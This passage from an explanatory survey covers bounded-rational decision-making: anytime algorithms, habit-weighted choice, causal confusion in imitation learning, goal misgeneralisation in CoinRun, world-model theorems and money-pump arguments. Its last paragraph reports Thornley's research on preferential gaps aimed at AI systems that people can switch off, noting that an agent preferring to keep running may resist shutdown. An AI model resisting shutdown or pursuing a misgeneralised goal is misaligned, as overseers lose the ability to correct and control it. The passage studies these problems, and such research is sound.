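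The last line adds up what each reader contributes. The slow reader now finishes after 8 seconds, which is soon enough for 20% of letters, and on those it raises the accuracy from 50% to 90%. Russell and Subramanian's algorithm applies the same sum to longer sequences. If Sᵢ(t) is the highest value of a sequence whose last reader is i and which ends at time t, then

Sᵢ(t) = the largest value, over every less accurate reader k, of Sₖ(t − tᵢ) + (qᵢ − qₖ) × P(the deadline is later than t)

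where tᵢ is the running time of reader i and qᵢ is its accuracy. Starting with no reader at all counts as one of the options, with an accuracy of zero. They prove that this finds an optimal sequence for any distribution of deadlines, in a time proportional to n²L for n readers with a total running time of L. The designer does this once, so the sorter spends no time on it.

In a simulation with 40 neural networks as readers, the best sequence and the best single network both peaked at about six letters a minute, where the sequence earned about 7% more on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew when the researchers made arrival times more variable. They assumed the relation between running time and accuracy instead of measuring it on real mail, so the 7% illustrates the theorem but doesn't predict what a post office would gain.

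The designer may also have to learn the readers and their accuracy from data. If each learned reader is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each accuracy estimate is off by at most δ, the resulting program loses at most ε + 2δ compared with the optimum. A designer with enough data to keep both errors small can therefore build a program that is close to optimal.

A designer who doesn't know the distribution of deadlines can still do fairly well by combining programs designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and running them in sequence. In this simple setting at least, a machine four times as fast makes up for not knowing the distribution, because the combination is then at least as good at every moment as the best program for any particular distribution. The factor is four because, whatever the actual deadline is, one of the programs was designed for a deadline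 at most twice as long, and running all the shorter ones first at most doubles the total time again.

### Habits with a limited amount of thought

An agent can also combine the two approaches, starting from a stored habit and departing from it only as far as its resources allow. In *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, Gottwald and Braun (2018) describe the habit as a probability p₀(x) for each action x. The agent then chooses new probabilities p(x) that maximise its expected utility within a limited distance of p₀. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(x) log(p(x)/p₀(x)), which measures how much information the agent has to process to get from p₀ to p.

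The solution is a simple formula:

p(x) = p₀(x) × exp(βU(x)) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is how much processing the agent can do per unit of utility. At β = 0 the agent follows its habit and ignores utility. As β grows without limit, the probability that the agent picks the best action approaches 1.

Suppose the better of two actions has utility 1 and the worse has utility 0, but by habit the agent chooses the better one only 20% of the time. At β = 1, the probability of choosing the better action is 0.2e / (0.2e + 0.8), or about 40%. At β = 5, it is about 97%. The same amount of thought raises this probability less when the agent has a stronger habit of choosing the worse action. If the agent chose the better action only 1% of the time by habit, β = 5 would raise the probability to just 60%.

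An agent can produce these probabilities without comparing the two actions. It draws an action from its habit and accepts it with probability exp(β(U − 1)), and if it rejects the action, it draws again. It always accepts the better action, and β sets how readily it accepts the worse one. At β = 1, it accepts the worse one 37% of the time and needs about two draws on average. At β = 5, it accepts the worse one less than 1% of the time and needs about five. Ortega and colleagues simulated this kind of random satisficing with a million options.

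The formula also shows why a limited agent shouldn't simply force itself to take the best action. In the example, choosing the better action every time would take log(1/0.2) = 1.61 units of processing. At β = 1, each unit of processing subtracts one unit of utility, so the agent would end up with 1 − 1.61 = −0.61. Following its habit blindly would give it 0.20, and following the formula would give it 0.30 after processing is subtracted.

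The agent may also be able to choose its habit. Gottwald and Braun show that the best habit gives each action the probability that the agent ends up taking it, averaged over all the situations the agent meets. An agent can find this habit by repeatedly working out its choices from the current habit and then resetting the habit to the average of those choices.

An agent with little capacity can do best with a completely rigid habit. Suppose action A is right in 20% of situations and action B in 80%, with utility 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. At β = 5, the best habit is close to 20% A and 80% B, and the agent usually adjusts correctly. At β = 1, the best habit is to always choose B, which gives an average utility of 0.80. Keeping a habit of 20% A and adjusting it each time would give only 0.75 after subtracting the penalty for adjusting. Always choosing B is best whenever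 β is below log 4, or about 1.39.

### An imaginary adversary

The same formula describes an agent that expects someone to tamper with its payoffs. In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Lee (2014) imagine that the agent first chooses its probabilities, and an adversary then subtracts a cost C(x) from the utility of each action. The adversary also pays a penalty that grows exponentially with the cost it imposes. They prove that the agent's best probabilities in this game are those that maximise

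min over C of Σ p(x)[U(x) − C(x)] + Σ p₀(x) exp(βC(x))

and that these are exactly the probabilities in the habit formula. The adversary's best reply is C(x) = (1/β) log(p(x) / (βp₀(x))), so it charges most for the actions that the agent has increased most relative to its habit.

In the example with β = 1, the agent has raised the probability of the better action from 0.20 to 0.40. The adversary subtracts 0.70 from that action's utility of 1 and adds 0.30 to the worse action's utility of 0, because the worse action's cost is negative. Both actions are now worth 0.30, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. Ortega and Lee prove that the adversary always makes the agent indifferent in this way, as in a mixed-strategy equilibrium of a game. If the agent had put all its probability on the better action, the adversary would have subtracted 1.61 and left it with −0.61, the same result as when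 the agent forces itself to ignore its habit.

As β rises, the penalty for reducing a payoff by a given amount rises steeply, so the adversary interferes less and the agent can safely concentrate on the best action. A plain expected-utility maximiser corresponds to an adversary that can't change the payoffs. The adversary gives a limited agent a reason to randomise, because spreading its choices reduces what the adversary can take from any one of them.

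The theorem guarantees the best result against one imaginary adversary, but a real opponent may be weaker or stronger, so the guarantee is not much protection. The penalty that limits the imaginary adversary depends on the agent's own habit and on β, and it does not apply to a dishonest seller. The seller might also leave the unusual actions alone and tamper with a product that the agent buys out of habit.

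### Rules and search in a new game

*Legal Is Not Good* (Lucca, 2026) compared rules and calculation directly in hexfolk, a strategy game that Lucca wrote for the paper in November 2026. Two players expand across an island of 11 by 11 hexagons, build units and capture cities. A player wins by taking the enemy capital or by having the higher score after 30 rounds. Both players see the whole board, and combat involves no chance.

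Four of the players need no language model and differ in how much they calculate. The rule player follows a short priority list, such as capturing a city if possible, then making a winning attack, then keeping units at cities. The one-step player tries every legal action on a copy of the board and picks the one that scores best after accounting for the damage the opponent could do next turn. The greedy player is the game's own tuned AI. The search player simulates each promising action five turns ahead. Each pair of players played 200 games, one from each side on each of 100 maps, and Lucca committed to the test plan in writing before each set of games. A fifth player chose its moves at random.

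| Player | Time per move | Wins against the rule player | Wins against the one-step player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.1 ms | 2% | 3% |
| Rule | 0.1 ms | – | 69% |
| Greedy | 0.2 ms | 65% | 71.5% |
| One-step | 2.6 ms | 30% | – |
| Search | 60.7 ms | 95% | 89% |

The one-step player took 26 times as long per move as the rule player and still lost to it more than twice as often as it won. Lucca's explanation is that the priority list amounts to a coherent plan of expanding, capturing and defending, while the one-step player just picks whichever next position looks best. The search player, which calculated further ahead, did beat the rule player, winning 95% of their games, but it took about 600 times as long.

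These results fit Russell and Subramanian's theorem about known deadlines. With 1 millisecond per move, the greedy player is the best of the five. It is still the best with 10 milliseconds, because the one-step player finishes in time but plays worse. With 100 milliseconds, the search player is clearly best.

Besides its extra time, the search player benefited from having a good model of two of its opponents, the greedy player and the rule player. When it plays a game forward, it assumes its opponent will move like one of those two, whichever gives the worse outcome. But it also won 89% of its games against the one-step player, which it did not model, so most of its strength must come from looking ahead.

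Lucca also tested some cheap AI models. Two small language models lost every game to the rule player and lost far more often than they won against the random player. The best model, which is built to choose from a list of options, took about 400 milliseconds per move. It won 20 of 50 games against the rule player, lost 27 and drew three. The study has a single author, covers only one game and includes none of the strongest current models, so it can't show how rules compare with AI models in general.

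### Stable conditions and chosen cases

All of these results depend on the agent continuing to meet the same kinds of cases in the same proportions. Şimşek tested each regression and rule on pairs from the dataset that supplied its training cases. Russell and Subramanian assume that letters always arrive according to the same probabilities, but they consider this requirement too restrictive for agents that learn, partly because what an agent learns can affect which cases it meets later. Lucca's reference players met opponents that didn't change their play from game to game.

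An agent with a rigid habit of always choosing action B earns 0.80 as long as B is right in 80% of situations. If that share falls to 40%, the agent will keep choosing B and earn 0.40. A regression fitted to old data has the same problem, so calculating doesn't protect an agent unless it also notices the change.

The results also depend on nobody choosing which cases the agent faces. The lexicographic rule can go wrong on only one of the 28 pairs of lamps with three yes/no attributes. But a seller with a well-rated, expensive and slow lamp could list it next to badly rated, cheap and fast ones on every page, so that the agent faces only that pair.

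## Why do learned shortcuts fail when conditions change?

Learned shortcuts also often fail when conditions change without anyone choosing the agent's cases, because training can't separate a cue from the real cause of success while the two occur together.

Suppose the shopping agent learns to predict whether the user will like a lamp. Let x₁ be 1 if the lamp has good specifications and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if it has a "best seller" badge and 0 otherwise. The agent predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The user likes exactly the lamps with good specifications, so the right answer is always x₁. If every good lamp in training had a badge and no bad lamp did, then x₁ = x₂ and the prediction equals (w₁ + w₂)x₁. Any two weights that add to 1 fit the training data perfectly. The agent may rely on the specifications, the badge or a mixture, and more purchases of the same kind won't change that. If the site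 later gives badges to bad lamps too, the agent predicts w₂ for them when the right answer is 0.

*CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee while the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to locate the cup by looking for the bowl. If it does, it will grasp the cup reliably while the two stay together but fail when somebody moves the bowl.

### Copying a driver

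Imitation learning makes the problem worse. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict an expert's actions from what the expert saw. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a network that learns to drive from video showing both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on.

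This shortcut does very well on recorded driving. Suppose the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. In a minute of video at ten frames a second, with one stretch of braking, the rule "brake if the light is on" is right on 598 of 600 frames, missing only the frames where the driver starts and stops braking. But on the road, the network must brake before the light comes on, and it brakes only when the light is on, so it never starts braking.

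De Haan and colleagues call this causal confusion, or causal misidentification. They tested it on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input, which in the games meant printing a small number on the screen. Networks given this input needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score as networks without it, or never reached it. In Pong, the network with the extra number predicted the expert's moves on unseen demonstrations more accurately but played worse.

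They also point to an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't, but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other. The results varied widely, so the exact ratio means little. Developers can't rely on a good score on held-out recordings to rule out this failure, because the misleading cue works in those recordings too.

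De Haan and colleagues propose finding the true causes by experiment. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of true causes, so they train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden. They then let it act with different subsets and estimate from the total reward which inputs help. On the control tasks, this found the true causes within tens of trials. But they had planted the misleading cue themselves, and the method needs either a reward signal or an expert who can answer questions.

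Later methods relax these requirements. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses networks that repeat the previous action, and its method needs no trials in the environment. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to find inputs to hide, without asking an expert. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked, and still describes the confusion as a common problem. The confusion also affects agents that learn from people's preferences instead of their actions. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study of three robot tasks in which the learned reward relied on the wrong features even after many comparisons.

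### The coin at the end of the level

An agent that learns by trial and error from a correct reward can pick up the same kind of shortcut. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

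Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from simple incompetence. The agent kept its skills but used them to reach the wrong place, whereas an incompetent agent would have got stuck or died.

To find out what the agent had learned, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values when the agent was just in front of the wall. So one training run had produced two shortcuts, "move right" in the policy and "be next to the wall" in the estimate of reward.

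A shortcut can also form when the cue is imperfect. In another game, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always useful. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

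More varied training helps. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the failures. The lamp equation shows why a few exceptions can have a large effect. A single bad lamp with a badge forces w₂ to be 0 and therefore w₁ to be 1. A replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that an agent trained with coins across the rightmost 20% of each level could find them anywhere.

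Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept heading for that corner until they had spread the cheese over a fairly large region. *CoinRun* (2023) instead has the agent keep learning in the changed levels without any information about reward, and reports that it then pursues the coin correctly. This approach requires access to the new conditions, which developers often don't have in advance.

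### Many local rules or one procedure?

Larger models might avoid these failures if they learned general procedures. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a procedure in four language models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3). They gave each model short problems such as 226 − 68. They then replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed.

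Nikankin and colleagues identified components of Llama3-8B that accounted for 96% of its performance on arithmetic problems. Most of this came from about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers. Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One became active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to such a pattern, and concluded that the models combine many of these heuristics.

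Suppose one neuron boosts answers between 150 and 180, another boosts answers that end in 8, and a third boosts answers between 140 and 165. No neuron subtracts, but 158 is the only number that all three boost. A collection of such neurons can be accurate where their patterns overlap enough and fail where they don't. The study covers small-number problems that the models answered correctly in one step, so it doesn't show how a current model works through a long calculation in writing.

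Orbits provide a test in which the underlying law is known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions.

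In Newton's law, the gravitational force between two masses, m₁ and m₂, is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between them. The transformer's predictions fitted a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none resembled Newton's. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law every time.

This comparison is a little unfair, because a light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, whereas the force on it does. The positions therefore contain little information about the planet's mass, which is part of the law. But that doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas also left out distance, which the positions do show. Vafa and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a different kind of network recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbits, after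 its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

They found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Their networks, trained to predict legal moves, were right about 90% of the time. The researchers then gave random labels to boards and checked how the networks extended the labels to new games. On scales where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, the same as an untrained copy. It scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, below the untrained copy's 0.84. All the networks tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves, which they had never needed to tell apart.

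*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) discusses contrasting evidence from an Othello network that also learned to predict legal moves and turned out to represent the board. When researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match. The two findings are compatible, because a network can use its representation of the board to choose moves and still not rely on it when learning something new.

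### When an agent must have a model

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that stays close to optimal under enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model, so shortcuts alone are not enough for such an agent. The model describes which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities. The proof shows how to recover it from the agent's choices.

Suppose an observer wants to know how often the unknown seller's lamps arrive. With the same $30 gain and $20 loss as before, buying is worthwhile if the chance of delivery is above 40%. The observer tells the agent that a strike will stop all deliveries with probability p. If the usual chance of delivery is q, it is now (1 − p)q, and an optimal agent stops buying when this falls to 0.4. If the agent stops at p = 5/9, then q = 0.4 / (4/9) = 0.9.

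The observer can then put a badge on every lamp and repeat the exercise, then remove every badge and repeat it again. If the agent stops buying at the same p both times, badges have no effect on delivery. In general, the proof finds the mixtures of changes at which the best decision switches and calculates the probabilities from them. It covers every variable that affects the agent's utility, including ones the agent never observes.

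The theorem's conditions are demanding. The agent must know what has changed and cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including random mixtures of those changes. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the decision must not affect the environment, though Richens and Everitt think they could drop that last condition. The theorem also does not hold in rare cases where the probabilities happen to cancel out. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing.

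Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Here the model is the set of probabilities P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent must handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. The error in each recovered probability is then at most

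√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.9 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.14 for 11-step goals and 0.045 for 101-step goals. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

In the proof, the agent faces either-or goals. Suppose it will order 100 lamps and must bet at the start on whether more than k will arrive. If it bets that more than 89 will arrive when k is 89, but that at most 90 will when k is 90, each lamp has about a 90% chance of arriving.

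This doesn't work for goals that end after a single step. If an agent prefers one seller to another for a single order, we can infer only that the first is more likely to deliver. The chances could be 90% and 80%, or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on one-step goals gives no information about the size of any one probability. The theorem also doesn't cover the CoinRun agent, because that agent had only one goal.

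The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of a finite environment, that the probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses agents that see only part of the state. In a simulation with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even though their agents failed completely at some goals.

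The theorem shows that the policy contains a model, but not whether the agent plans with it. Studies from 2023 and 2025 suggest that agents trained without an explicit model may sometimes learn to plan anyway.

The theorems and the orbit experiment seem to conflict because they use "world model" in different senses. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term covers a wide range of systems, and a model only has to capture what its purpose requires. The orbit transformer predicts the next position very well, which is close to what Richens and colleagues mean by a model. Vafa and colleagues also require the network to reuse Newton's laws on a new task.

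Richens and colleagues also show that coping with changed conditions takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. If good lamps and badges always appear together, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing whether quality leads to badges or badges lead to quality. The agent needs this knowledge only when something changes one of them, and that is when shortcuts fail.

### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

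Recovering a model in this way requires watching the agent under many goals or changes. An observer who has seen it in only one environment can infer much less. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much such an observer can infer about an agent that always picks the best option according to its own model. They assume that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the original environment.

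One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original environment, A works for 60% of patients and B for 40%. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients on a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of the original patients had. A worked for all of that 40%, and B worked for half of them.

The observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose, even though A seems obvious, because nobody has seen what happens when the other 60% of patients have this blood pressure. The AI's model could agree with everything the observer has seen and still imply that B would work for all of these patients and A for none. A's success rate would then be 40% and B's would be 20% + 60% = 80%, so the AI would choose B.

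In this simple case, the observer can rule out B only if

P(A works and blood pressure is at the new level) + P(B fails and blood pressure is at the new level) > 1,

where both probabilities come from the original environment. Suppose that 90 of every 100 original patients had the new blood pressure, and that A would work for 70 of them and B for 40. The sum is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. Even if B worked for all ten of the remaining patients and A for none, A would still win by 70 to 50. Prediction is therefore easier when the new conditions were already common in the old ones.

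Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range of models it could have. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that something has changed but not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision it might make.

Prediction becomes harder still if the agent may be pursuing something other than the reward it was trained on. If the observer knows only that the AI's own measure of health agrees with the real one at least 90% of the time when a treatment works, A could be up to 64 percentage points worse than B by the AI's measure, instead of 40. Without any known link between the two measures, the observer can learn nothing from past behaviour. Someone who had watched the CoinRun agent only in its training levels could not have told whether it was pursuing the coin or the right-hand end of the level, because the coin was always at that end.

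These limits apply to an agent that has a model and chooses the best option under it. An agent that follows a shortcut may do neither, so it could choose B even where the calculation rules B out.

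## Must an agent that does not maximise expected utility be exploitable?

An agent that relies on a shortcut can lose money by accident when conditions change. Some writers on AI safety make the stronger claim that if an agent does not maximise expected utility, a trader who knows its preferences can make it lose money for certain. On that view, a rule is safe only where it leads to the same choices as maximising expected utility.

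Bales sets out the argument as follows:

- A trader can lead any agent that does not maximise expected utility to a sure loss.
- Highly capable AI systems will not be open to sure losses, because these get in the way of competence and a lot of work will go into making the systems competent.
- So highly capable AI systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility.

He rejects both premises. The claim about sure losses starts from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions.

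| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | If the agent prefers A to B, it prefers a gamble on A or C to the same gamble on B or C |
| Continuity | If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble on A or C is better than B and another is worse |

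The remaining step in the argument is to show that an agent that breaks any one of these conditions can end up with a sure loss. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, goes through the conditions one by one. He aims to show that breaking them is irrational, which is not quite the same as predicting what capable machines will do.

### Pumping money out of a cycle

An agent that follows the rule of ignoring small differences in quality prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose it owns A and $10, and a trader offers it three swaps for a fee of $1 each.

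| Offer | Why the agent accepts | What it then has |
|---|---|---|
| C for A and $1 | It prefers C to A | C and $9 |
| B for C and $1 | It prefers B to C | B and $8 |
| A for B and $1 | It prefers A to B | A and $7 |

The trader now has the same goods as before and $3 more, and can start again.

This works only under four assumptions:

- The agent accepts the fee. Gustafsson argues that anyone who prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, so there is some amount, perhaps tiny, that they would pay for it.
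- The agent does not look ahead. It treats each offer as if no other would follow.
- The agent ignores past trades. With a record of them, it could refuse to buy back something it used to own.
- The trader knows the agent's preferences. One who got the order wrong and began by offering B for A would get a refusal.

An agent that knows all three offers in advance avoids exploitation by working backwards from the last one. It would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave it with A and $7, while refusing would leave it with C and $9. It prefers C to A, so it would refuse the second offer. The first offer is then a choice between C with $9 and A with $10, and the agent accepts. It pays a dollar for something it prefers, as in any ordinary purchase.

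### An agent that looks ahead

Gustafsson therefore designed a pump for agents that do look ahead. The agent again owns A and $10. It knows that the trader will make up to three offers and will leave as soon as it accepts one:

1. Pay $1 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B, with no fee.
3. Swap A for C, with no fee.

If the agent refused all three offers, it would keep A and its $10. But it knows every offer from the start, and it knows that it would accept the third because it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B now and C later, and it would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A with $9 and B with $10. The agent prefers A to B by more than a dollar, so it pays the dollar and ends up with A and $9.

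The trader makes money because the agent pays to protect itself from its own later choices. Gustafsson also describes a longer version in which the agent pays over $1,000,000 to keep A, provided that adding a penny to every option doesn't change its preferences.

He put the payment first because some other pumps for agents that look ahead depend on what the agent would do after making an irrational choice. A critic can object that an agent that has just chosen irrationally has no reason to trust its next decision. In this pump, the rational choice at the first offer ends the game, so the argument doesn't depend on that trust.

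### Sticking to a plan

The agent could also decide at the outset to refuse all three offers, and then do so. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Gustafsson finds fault with every explanation in the literature of how an agent would carry it out.

One answer is that the agent keeps its preferences but acts against them, refusing C at the third offer even though it prefers C to A, all things considered. Gustafsson considers this irrational, since by then nobody is asking for a fee and the plan no longer achieves anything the agent wants. Another answer is that the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan. This saves the dollar, but only by removing the cycle in its preferences, which supports the view that the cycle was the problem.

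The agent might instead make itself unable to accept later offers. Gustafsson replies that the original problem doesn't contain this option, and that we could add it at a price too high to be worth paying. Finally, the agent might care about keeping to its plans, so that "C after breaking my plan" is a worse outcome than C. He compares this to honouring a sunk cost, because at the third offer the agent's only remaining reason to refuse C is that it earlier decided to.

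These are objections about rationality, and a programmer could agree with all of them and still give a shopping agent the rule "never pay to keep what you already own", so that it keeps its dollar. But the programmer also has to decide what the agent does about the free swaps. Whichever of A, B and C it ends up with, it prefers another, so the programmer has to overrule one of its preferences, which largely removes the cycle by hand.

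### Options that are neither ranked nor equal

An agent can also fail to maximise expected utility without having cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent choosing a present for the user's friend prefers neither a concert ticket nor an old book. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the ticket would make it prefer the ticket. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete. No utility function fits these preferences if we treat the gap as a tie, because the book would need the same utility as both the ticket alone and the ticket plus a dollar, yet the agent prefers the ticket plus a dollar to the ticket alone.

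A trader can try to exploit the gap with two offers, in what Gustafsson calls the Single-Souring Money Pump. The agent holds the ticket. The trader offers the book for it, and the agent may accept because it doesn't prefer the ticket. The trader then offers the ticket back for the book and $1. The agent has no preference between the book and the ticket with a dollar less, so it may accept again. If it does, it has its original ticket back but is a dollar poorer.

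Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor scheme. The agent could just as well refuse the second offer, and then the trader has only swapped a book for a ticket. A cautious agent would also refuse the first offer, because accepting it could lead to something worse than the ticket but not to anything the agent prefers to it.

His stronger scheme turns that caution against the agent. It still holds the ticket, and the trader again leaves after the first acceptance:

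1. Pay $1 and keep the ticket.
2. Pay $2 and keep the ticket.
3. Swap the ticket for the book.
4. Swap the ticket for the book and pay $1.

At the fourth offer, the agent might accept or refuse. So refusing the third risks ending up with the book and a dollar less, with no chance of anything it prefers to the book, and a cautious agent would take the book. The second offer is then a choice between the ticket less $2 and the book, and the agent might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks a loss of $2, with no chance of anything the agent prefers to the ticket less $1, so the cautious agent pays the dollar.

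The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a simple defence in which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. In the two-offer scheme, an agent that has given up the ticket will not take the ticket less a dollar, so it keeps the book. The rule also defeats the four-offer scheme. By the fourth offer, the agent has turned down the free book, so it can't take the book less a dollar and would keep the ticket. It also can't pay $2, because it has refused to pay $1. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to the ticket or the book, with no payment, so the agent has no reason to pay.

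Thornley also shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent knows which offers are coming, looks ahead, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule could conflict with its preferences only if the agent prefers Y to Z, but the rule requires Z because Y is worse than X. By transitivity, Z is then also worse than X, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept X. The proof fails for the A, B, C cycle because B is worse than A and C is worse than B, but C is not worse than A.

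Gustafsson assumes that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still get. On this view, a ticket the agent no longer has should not affect whether it accepts the next offer. That is reasonable advice about sunk costs, but here the agent has no preference between the two things it can still get. It has to break the tie somehow, and it loses nothing by using Thornley's rule.

The rule requires memory, because an agent that starts each session with a blank record could swap the ticket for the book on Monday, then trade the book and a dollar to get the ticket back on Tuesday.

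### Is there a coherence theorem?

Thornley uses this to argue more broadly that no theorem proves that an agent must either act as an expected-utility maximiser or be liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. AI safety writers often refer to "coherence theorems" that supposedly prove this.

The theorems that people cite do not prove that such an agent must be exploitable. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the four conditions to a utility function and does not deal with losses. Dutch book theorems are about sure losses, but they restrict only an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it shows that an undominated policy maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence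 and continuity also rely on completeness, so a good defence of incomplete preferences weakens all of them.

One critic replied with a small theorem. Suppose an agent names a price, positive or negative, for switching from any situation to any other, and no round trip costs it money in total. If it would pay to move from the first situation to the second, and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to return to the first, because otherwise the round trip would cost it money. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. The proof also assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every switch.

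The critic agreed with him about the mathematics and objected mainly to his definition, since every theorem has assumptions and a plain-English summary will leave some out. So part of this dispute is about words. But the completeness assumption matters, because an agent with gaps in its preferences can apparently avoid sure losses.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that such an agent still loses something and has a reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. Their example is two people who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy. David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John blocks a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

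A contract can help them both. Suppose that, over 100 dinners, ten mushroom pizzas would become anchovy if John dropped his objection, and twenty anchovy pizzas would become pepperoni if David dropped his. They agree that John will always give way and that a coin toss will decide whether David does. On average, they eat ten more pepperoni pizzas, ten fewer mushroom pizzas and the same number of anchovy pizzas as before. The pair now acts more like a single agent with complete preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent with them can do better by committing to more complete ones.

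They present this as a sketch and list several weaknesses. The sketch assumes that John and David expect the same offers, and that they plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Contracts also take effort to draw up, and bargaining can fail when each side hides how much it wants something.

Thornley's main objection, in a reply to *Why Not Subagents*, is that *Why Not Subagents* considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a "myopic veto rule" that refuses any swap to which one subagent objects. His own rule lets the two subagents go from mushroom to anchovy and from anchovy to pepperoni without a contract, and stops them from going from pepperoni to anchovy and then down to mushroom. The pizza example therefore shows that the veto is a bad rule, but not that every agent with incomplete preferences should complete them.

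### Does the defence fill the gaps anyway?

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* turns this kind of defence into a general rule and proves that it works. At each step, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable to it and picks one that was not already worse than another such plan. Such an agent never ends up with something worse than another available plan would have given it, even if it is uncertain about what will happen. Its preferences don't need to be fully transitive, as long as no chain of "at least as good as" comparisons that includes a strict preference leads back to its start.

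If the agent follows whichever plan currently looks best, the proof for uncertain cases assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards. The proof doesn't need this assumption if the agent plans by working backwards from the end.

But the rule might slowly complete the agent's preferences. After giving up the ticket for the book, the agent refuses to swap back for the ticket minus a dollar, as it would if it preferred the book. After thousands of trades, it might refuse so many swaps that it behaves like an agent with complete preferences.

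This matters to Thornley because he wants to use gaps to build AI systems that people can switch off. An agent that prefers to keep running may resist, and one that prefers to stop may try to get itself switched off. Indifference would not be enough, because any small advantage to either option would give the agent a preference. A gap would remain despite small advantages, as long as the agent does not replace it with a preference.

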